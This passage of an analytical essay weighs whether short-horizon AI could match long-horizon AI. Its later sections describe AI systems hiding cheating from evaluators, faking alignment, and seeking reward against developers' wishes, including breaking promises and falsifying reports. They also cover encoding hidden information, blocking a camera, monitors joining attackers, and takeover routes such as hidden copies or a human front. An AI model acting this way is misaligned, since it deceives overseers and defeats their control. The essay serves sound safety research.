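The British East India Company, by contrast, built on its early victories. In the 1750s it was a trading firm with a few fortified ports in India. In 1757 its small army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, mainly because the Company had conspired with one of the ruler's own commanders. It won a harder battle at Buxar in 1764, and the next year the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The taxes paid for more Indian soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. The Company's army grew from about 18,000 troops in 1763 to more than 150,000 in 1805. By 1849 the Company controlled nearly all of India, directly or through dependent princes.

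The Company lost battles too. In 1780 the southern state of Mysore destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000 at Pollilur, but Bengal's taxes could pay for another army.

The Company's rivals also copied its methods. Mysore and the Marathas, the strongest powers left in India, drilled infantry in the European style and cast good cannon. In *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India* (2003), the historian Randolf Cooper argues that the Marathas had roughly matched the British in weapons by 1803. He attributes the British victory largely to money and credit, which they used partly to lure away the Marathas' European officers. By then the Company had lost most of its original military edge but still had the revenue that edge had brought.

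The Company did not follow a long-range plan either. Its directors in London often objected to the cost of expansion, and in 1784 Parliament formally condemned schemes of conquest in India. Governors and generals dealt with one crisis at a time and usually gained land in the process. This is good evidence for the third position, since it shows that a string of short-range successes can produce lasting dominance that nobody planned.

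Ninety-two years also passed between Plassey and the annexation of the Punjab. For much of that time Indian rulers treated the Company as one power among several, and often as a useful ally against a neighbour. In Vietnam, the Americans spent money on each battle and gained no revenue from it. Their enemy could also retreat to the North, which American ground troops never invaded, partly because the US feared that China would enter the war.

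### AI at each level of war

AI has done well at narrow tactical tasks. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated dogfight contest in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The AI had exact information about both aircraft and a single aim, to shoot down its opponent.

Those advantages rarely exist in strategy. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay treat machine learning as a way to make prediction easier, but a decision also requires data to predict from and judgement about which outcomes are worth having. They expect automation to work where good data are plentiful and people agree on what counts as success, as in much of logistics. Strategy usually lacks both conditions, because major wars are few and unlike one another, enemies deceive, and leaders disagree about what they are fighting for.

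Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make human judgement more important in war. They also expect enemies to attack each other's data, and predict confusion and friction instead of quick robotic victories. Barak and Edelman describe a similar pattern but attribute it to chaos, which would limit any strategist. But an AI could overcome the shortage of data that Goldfarb and Lindsay describe if it learned from realistic simulations. Their sharp line between prediction and judgement also fits today's language models less well, because people now ask them to weigh aims as well as forecast outcomes.

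Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen are more sceptical. In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2024), they argue that commanders at every level, including the tactical, must find the best explanation for incomplete evidence in unprecedented situations, and that AI trained on past patterns can't do this. That argument now looks weak, because finding a fault in unfamiliar software requires similar reasoning, and agents now complete software tasks that take people many hours.

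Kenneth Payne tested strategic behaviour more directly in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by having leading language models play the heads of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models bluffed and tried to work out each other's intentions, so they can evidently reason about strategy in some detail. In almost every game, at least one of them used tactical nuclear weapons. But the games ended with the crisis, so they can't show whether the winner would have been better off ten years later. In Vietnam, the Americans won most of the major battles but failed to turn those wins into lasting success.

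### AI research that speeds up AI research

In AI research, one success can make the next easier, as taxes did in Bengal. Much of the work is short and can be checked. A researcher can soon find out whether a program runs faster or whether a change in training lowers a model's error rate. A better model can then help build its successor.

The most detailed outside evidence that this is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as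 it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an Anthropic index of its models' capabilities, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

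METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But AI could not yet make major contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of building a model.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. That analysis is the missing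 evidence most relevant to whether gains will keep accumulating. Anthropic said it removed the information because publishing it could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks rivals could copy some of its gains if they knew how it had made them.

### What a doubling requires

A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because they find better methods. If only the second has sped up, better methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computers to run experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

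rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

Because of the square root, the models improve by much less than labour increases. Cotra still thinks the process could compound extremely fast, since each better model would speed up researchers again. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

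Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration came from AI, and estimates that it was less than half after allowing for the extra computers used in experiments. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computers. Tadepalli uses a similar model, with labour raised to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45, so doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

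The disagreement affects how easily anyone could stop the process. If a developer can speed up using only its own AI, it can do so in private. But if it also needs ever more chips, it has to buy them from other companies, and a government can block the sales.

### Where gains get stuck

Other software developers write far more code with AI but publish only slightly more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, their output changed as follows.

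| What developers produced | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app stores studied, but total use of new apps did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, take two stages that count equally:

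output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Unless people also review more, even unlimited code can't raise output by more than 26%.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) observed such a bottleneck in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

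These studies may have little bearing on a company that uses its code to train the next model. Such a company doesn't have to find customers for every program, and Demirer and colleagues note that they could not observe software that firms build for internal use. They also had no direct measure of quality. The company would still need to check its agents' work, but it might avoid the limits that come from publishing and selling software.

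Science has more physical stages, and there too the delay has moved, in this case to testing and checking. In a survey of more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to check AI's output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT for research, which means that much of the help goes to desk work.

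Blekhman explains in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the total. But people can also remove bottlenecks. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The AI that designs drugs is only one of the laboratory's six parts. The company also had to build facilities for making the compounds and testing them on cells and mice.

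An AI that wanted to turn scientific skill into power would likewise have to obtain laboratories, machines and people, and each would take time and attract attention. AI research requires fewer of these steps because most of its experiments run on computers, so gains there are likely to accumulate faster than in biology or manufacturing.

### Outgrowing everyone else

If an actor keeps its gains and reinvests them, its advantage compounds. Take an actor that produces 5% of the world's output, slightly more than Germany does, and grows 30% a year while everyone else grows 3%. The actor's output catches up with everyone else's combined when

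5 × 1.30ᵗ = 95 × 1.03ᵗ

so t = ln(19) / ln(1.30/1.03), or about 12.6 years.

| Years | The actor's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 12.6 | 50% |
| 15 | 63% |
| 20 | 85% |

This could happen without anyone losing a war or even becoming poorer, but it would take 12.6 years, which would give rivals time to respond. After five years the actor would produce more than any country except the United States and China, and no government could overlook it. Rivals could hire away its staff, copy its products, tax it, break it up or stop selling it chips. If copying raised everyone else's growth to 15%, parity would take 24 years. If bottlenecks held the actor's growth to 10% while the others stayed at 3%, parity would take 45 years. If everyone else began growing at 30% after three years, the actor's share would stay just below 10%.

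Much faster growth would leave less time for any of this. An actor that doubled its output every month would reach parity in a little over four months, less time than many court cases take.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a case in which growth itself speeds up. If advanced AI can do most kinds of work, a country can use its output to create more labour, which produces more output. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy. In the formula Forethought uses,

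Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant, an economy grows at a rate of k times its current size. Suppose two countries that don't trade start with 60 and 40 units, and k is 0.0005.

| Year | Growth rate of the larger | Growth rate of the smaller | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
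| 33 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

The larger country has no better technology or strategy than the smaller one and pulls away only because it started bigger. The formula gives infinite output a few months after year 33, so it can describe only a limited period. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. A country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the other 75% if they traded among themselves, so it would first need more than half. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the United States would need a smaller rise.

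The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Competing American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. German firms might use American AI to build advanced robots in Germany, and the knowledge would stay there. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

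A single company would find it harder still. In Forethought's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's total doubled every month, it would overtake the rest of the world in nine months. Forethought first estimated that, soon after AI reached human level, each doubling would take about a year. At that pace, the company would need almost nine years. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible, because AI might improve a great deal before the company began to build. Forethought deliberately leaves out military action, which a threatened government might well use.

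### When wins accumulate

An AI working against people's wishes could keep some gains much more easily than others. A court can freeze a bank account, and a data centre's owner can switch it off. Copies of the AI running secretly on thousands of other people's computers would be much harder to shut down. The East India Company controlled the territory it taxed and had an army to hold it. An AI whose money and computers legally belonged to someone else would be in a weaker position, however many contests it had won.

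Even an enormous lead can be short if rivals can copy it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. The bomb helped end the war with Japan within days, but the Americans did not turn their monopoly into control of the world, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb with help from spies. Software is usually easier to steal than a weapons industry. But a four-year lead might be long enough to secure lasting power for an AI whose abilities doubled every few months, if it used them to gain something its rivals couldn't copy, such as territory or control of the chip supply. Forethought gives the example of a country that makes a temporary lead permanent by using it to claim most of the solar system's energy.

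Bottlenecks limit how quickly one win can lead to another. Hacking and trading have fewer of them than building factories or winning over parliaments, so an AI might win thousands of contests online long before it had much power over anything physical. Rivals would have that time to respond if they noticed the wins.

Some wins are so large that the winner doesn't need to accumulate others. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in an afternoon. The emperor held so much authority that his capture kept the empire from organising an effective defence for years. But Pizarro also depended on a recent civil war and many thousands of local allies, and an independent Inca state held out until 1572. A break-in that gave an AI control of a country's weapons or power grid might have a similar effect. The danger of such wins depends less on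 the attacker's long-term skill than on how much a society lets a single person or system control.

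## Could people with short-horizon AI keep up with long-horizon AI?

Even if an AI were a better long-range strategist than any person, people might match it by using AI of their own. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive, with AI systems as engineers and advisers. The other consists entirely of AI. Both have superb engineers, so the firms differ only in their chief executives, and Barak and Edelman expect the AI chief executive to have a small advantage or none. Barak added in the comments that an AI might well be as good a chief executive as a person, but would not dominate people at that job as it does at chess.

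Their reassuring conclusion depends on the two firms being roughly evenly matched. A hostile AI would be like the all-AI firm, and the rest of humanity would be like the firm with a human leader.

### Reasons to expect an even contest

Kosoy objected that an AI could be far more efficient than a human brain. Barak replied that a person with ten times the memory and speed could certainly do more, but that people will have AI to help with everything that needs memory and speed. Kosoy doubted that a person with short-horizon AI would be equivalent to a person with greater memory and speed, at least for any kind of short-horizon AI that is easy to specify.

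People may trust a human leader more than an AI. A commenter on the essay argued that people would see a firm with a human in charge as less dangerous, which would help it win allies. Barak agreed, and thought an AI might have to be twice as good as a person to reach the same position. Kosoy answered that the AI might be better by a huge margin, or might use a human as a front, a role plenty of people would accept for the money and status. From the outside, a company whose human chief executive secretly takes orders from an AI would look just like one whose chief executive has AI advisers. Distrust would therefore hinder an AI much less if it hid its role than if it sought power openly.

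Barak and Edelman also point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order would fail 22 times before reaching 83, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, an AI could put enormous effort into finding a plan and then explain it to a leader who could never have found it.

This works only if the leader can judge the plan from the explanation. Christiano, who otherwise favored making use of the fact that checking is easier than producing, compared the leader to a layperson judging a debate between two senior Amazon engineers. He thinks the layperson has little chance of settling the debate on its merits, and that people get good results from experts by building trust over long periods. Barak answered that each proposal should promise progress on a simple measure. For example,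 an engineer can say that a change will make a website respond faster by a certain amount, and a manager can test this without understanding the code. That approach works well for websites, but no test this year can confirm that an alliance will last twenty years.

### Taking short-horizon parts from long-horizon systems

Second, Barak and Edelman claim that people may be able to extract powerful short-horizon parts from a long-horizon system. If so, whenever somebody built a better long-horizon AI, everyone else could get most of its abilities without its aims. They note that researchers already find useful components inside neural networks and reuse parts of trained networks for new tasks. Their main example is AlphaZero, some of whose components inspired improvements to Stockfish, a chess program built partly by hand. Stockfish went on to beat programs of AlphaZero's type.

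Christiano replied that nobody knows how to do this even in principle, and he did not find the Stockfish example compelling. Edelman agreed that extraction would probably be extremely hard. The example is also weak because Barak and Edelman themselves count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, so moving ideas from one chess program to another doesn't show that anyone can separate an ability from a long-range aim.

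Barak suggested that extraction might not be necessary, because developers would train systems on short-term goals from the start. The main problem would then be to keep these systems from acquiring long-term goals by accident. This position seems stronger than the original claim, but it makes the argument depend on how training affects an AI's goals.

### A leader who reads a thousand pages a day

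The commenter who compared how much Amazon's chief executive and an AI could read used the comparison to pose a dilemma for Barak and Edelman. If a firm's decisions depend on what one person can learn from a thousand pages of reports a day, that person is a bottleneck that an all-AI rival doesn't have. If the advisers' analysis already determines what to do, the person is unnecessary, and the firm has built a long-horizon AI by combining short-horizon ones.

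Suppose a firm has 1,000 possible strategies, whose true values follow a bell curve. The advisers rank them perfectly and give the leader a shortlist of the best three. On average, those three are about 3.0 standard deviations better than a typical strategy, and the best is about 3.2 better. A leader with flawless judgement would therefore do only 0.2 standard deviations better than one who picked from the shortlist at random. The advisers could also leave out any strategy without the leader knowing.

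One possible reply is that leaders have always depended on people who know more than they do. A president can't read every intelligence report, but can still set aims, ask a rival agency for a second opinion and dismiss an adviser who gets things wrong. Shareholders control companies while knowing even less. Barak and Edelman's human leader could likewise choose which measures matter and replace AI advisers that fail to improve them.

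This answers half of the dilemma. A leader who controls the aims is still needed, even if advisers work out nearly all the details. But this control works only if the leader can find out when an adviser has failed and the advisers don't all fail in the same way. Control also takes time, so a leader who needs a day to approve each change of plan may do well in a property business but lose badly in a cyberattack that is over in an hour.

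Firms that use agents heavily already have a mild version of this problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents did 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. At that rate, a researcher who spends two hours a day checking their output has about one minute for every 23 minutes of agent work. The researchers have handed over much of the detailed work but still set the priorities, as Barak and Edelman would expect.

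### When the human half of a team stops helping

Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that teams of people and computers consistently beat chess programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both used computers, a format called advanced chess. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that was also open to grandmasters with computers. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the teams no longer needed their human members.

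A person with a chess program can keep up with the same program playing alone by making every move it suggests, but then the person decides nothing, which is the second half of the commenter's dilemma. Barak and Edelman would reply that chess is the kind of contest they expect AI to dominate, and that running a company isn't.

People don't always know when to defer to an AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding the person tended to make the results worse. Teams also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text, which is discouraging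 for a leader whose job is to decide.

If a person overrules some of an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions, this improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong.

| AI's overall error rate | How much likelier than usual an error must be in the cases the person overrules |
|---|---|
| 25% | More than 2 times |
| 10% | More than 5 times |
| 1% | More than 50 times |

As the AI gets better, the person needs an ever sharper sense of when it has gone wrong.

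Those experiments used AI that is now very old, and most of the tasks were short. A later study suggests that better models alone don't solve the problem. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used any other sources they liked. Most of the models' knowledge was lost in the conversation. The participants were not experts, though, and an executive who works with the same AI advisers every day should learn to use them better.

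Teams of people and AI have the best prospects when neither is clearly better and they make different mistakes, as with the professional forecasters and AI bots of summer 2026. If there is little room to improve on human long-range strategy, as Barak and Edelman think, people could stay in that position for a long time. If there is a lot of room, people may eventually add nothing to the team, as happened in chess.

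### Telling short-horizon AI what to do

Another objection, from Kosoy, is that people may not be able to say what they want their AI to do. If people used short-horizon AI to defend against a long-horizon AI in a cyberwar, every step of the defence might be a short task, but someone would still have to define success. Kosoy asked how one would define "to hack" or "to prevent from hacking".

Barak answered that hacking is fairly well specified, because people already catalogue and score security flaws, and a program that exploits a flaw either works or doesn't. Kosoy conceded that hacking was an especially bad example, but argued that writing down exactly what a large piece of software should and shouldn't do would still take a colossal effort. Even a mathematical proof that the software is secure assumes that the hardware behaves as the proof says, and an attacker may find a flaw in the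 hardware. The difficulty is worse in other fields. For example, no quick test can show that a country's defences against engineered diseases are foolproof.

Barak's answer fits attack better than defence. A single break-in proves that an attack works, but a system isn't proven safe by however many attacks it survives. If a network has 1,000 flaws and the defenders' AI repairs 99.5% of them, five remain, and the attacker needs only one. People can most easily train AI on short, checkable tasks, so the AI they get may be better at attacking than at protecting them.

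Barak expected a cat-and-mouse game in which both sides get better tools and neither gains a lasting advantage. Barak and Edelman also hope that AI will let people prove far more software secure than they can today. Christiano thought defenders might eventually win in computer security, even against a much more capable attacker, but he considered the field unusual and expected other targets to be harder to protect. Kosoy's objection shows that having the same tools as an opponent is less useful when your own aim is harder to define, but it doesn't show that people would lose.

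### How short-range aims could become long-range ones

Christiano's main objection was that short-horizon AI might not stay short-horizon. A company training an AI to write software can have people read the code and the AI's explanation of it, or it can run the code and judge the results. Judging by results usually produces better software, so competition pushes companies towards it. But it also rewards the AI for anything that makes the results look good, including hiding problems from the people who measure the results.

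Suppose the company discovers some of this cheating months later and trains the AI not to repeat it. The AI might learn not to cheat, or it might learn to avoid only the cheating that people would discover later. In the second case, training meant to correct short-range misbehaviour would have lengthened the AI's horizon, because the AI would now take account of events well beyond the task.

Christiano illustrates this with a population in which 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and take any quick opportunity to cheat, while 5% have long-term goals and wait. If each round of correction removed half of the first group, the long-term share would rise from 5% to 63% after five rounds and 98% after ten. But the example leaves out systems that do the job honestly, which correction wouldn't remove either. If the population began with 75% cheats, 20% honest systems and 5% that wait, four-fifths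 of the systems left after correction removed the cheats would be honest. The danger therefore depends on how easily training produces honest systems, which the argument doesn't establish.

Edelman doubted that companies would let this happen, because an AI that fakes its results costs its employer money, as a dishonest employee does. Even a superhuman system would find it very hard to hide every trace, so some failures should come to light and cause alarm. Another commenter thought companies would respond by making the visible failures go away without looking for the cause, much as people overuse antibiotics. Christiano agreed that things had a good chance of working out, but thought the problem was easy to mishandle. In 2022 he put the chance of a significant problem with this sort of cheating at about 40%, and called the figure a wild guess.

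Christiano also described a more direct route, in which an AI happens to acquire some long-term goal during training. Any such goal would give the AI a reason to score well, because a good score would protect the goal from further changes. In training, it would look just like an AI with no such goal. Edelman replied that this would have to happen extremely consistently for the second loss-of-control hypothesis to be true, since one powerful short-horizon system without a hidden goal would be a counterexample.

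### What reinforcement learning teaches besides the task

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of Christiano's account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it expected the grader, the automatic program that scores its work, to reward. These are usually the same, so the researchers had to separate them.

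They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then did a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
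|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 programming tests, later versions were more inclined to follow the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

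This supports the first half of Christiano's account: training on results can produce a model that tries to satisfy whoever scores it, even against its developers' wishes. It doesn't show that the model's aims became longer-term. A model that tries to score well on its current task still has a short goal horizon. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish models that seek reward for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other aim. Most of their tasks were short, and the trend comes from a single training run.

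Barak and Edelman had predicted that an AI would pursue what its training rewards, and they treated this as reassuring. But it isn't reassuring for a leader who depends on AI advisers, because an adviser trained to score well may tell the leader whatever earns a good score.

The problem may grow as developers train models on a wider range of tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking likelier, plausibly because a trick for one task helps only with that task, while working out what the grader will reward helps with all of them. Training can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations. The company reports that the improvements extended well beyond the subjects used in training and persisted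 when people tried to undermine them. Developers' choice of what to reward evidently has a good deal of influence on what a model learns besides its task.

### Whose side the defenders would be on

Barak and Edelman propose using short-horizon systems to monitor other AI and to make computers more secure against attack. Christiano replied that if AI is superhuman at short tasks, people will come to rely on it for their defence, and the defending systems might join the attackers. When Edelman asked whether this assumed that the defenders also had long-term goals, Christiano said it did. If all the most effective AI systems had such goals and could get what they wanted by cooperating, the contest would be between AI and everyone else, and the tools that were supposed to put people on equal terms would be working against them.

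Suppose ten AI monitors each have a 10% chance of failing to report an attack. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are copies of one model and share a flaw, it is 10%. Using monitors from different developers, or ones trained in different ways, would bring the risk closer to the lower figure, unless similar training gives them all the same flaw.

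The objection is serious, but it assumes that alignment has already failed badly in nearly all the best systems. Barak and Edelman's argument requires only that people have some AI that is nearly as capable as the attacker and doesn't share its aims, which is a weaker condition than perfect alignment.

### Training AI to look one step ahead

One way to get such AI is to stop training from rewarding long-range schemes at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method that Google DeepMind designed for this purpose. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an AI to maximise

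reward now + later rewards

so an early action can earn credit for something it makes possible much later, including cheating. The new method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead maximises

reward now + an overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The AI can still learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why it is a good step. If the AI finds a clever way to exploit later events, it gains nothing in training by preparing for it.

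Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which was scored on those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests. With MONA, it scored lower during training, but its programs did better on separate tests that it never saw.

In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA version didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without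 knowing the nationality.

The third was a simple game in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole for a reward of 1 each. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can collect the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but an agent trained to look one step ahead didn't, because doing so brought no immediate reward or approval.

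The approval has to come from prediction, because when the researchers based it on what actually happened after a separate, fixed model used the summary, the hidden nationality came back. MONA also can't prevent one-step cheating, such as flattering a user. It removes only the reward for long-range schemes, so an AI that acquired a long-range aim in some other way might still pursue it.

MONA prevents an AI from learning strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a mistake and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor well enough by other means.

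The plans that MONA gives up are largely the ones Barak and Edelman call three-dimensional chess. If they are right that such plans are worth little in the real world, a firm that trains its advisers with MONA loses little. Otherwise, it will fall behind rivals that train theirs on results.

A firm might not accept even a modest loss on its own. One commenter on the essay supposed that training on long-range results improved AI only as much as a 50% increase in computing power would, and thought this could be enough to make almost everyone switch. Barak expected short-horizon systems to remain the economical choice for a long time, because the costs of such training would rise quickly with the horizon and the benefits would fall quickly. If he is wrong about the costs, firms might still stay with short-horizon AI, but they would need an agreement or a law that also bound their competitors.
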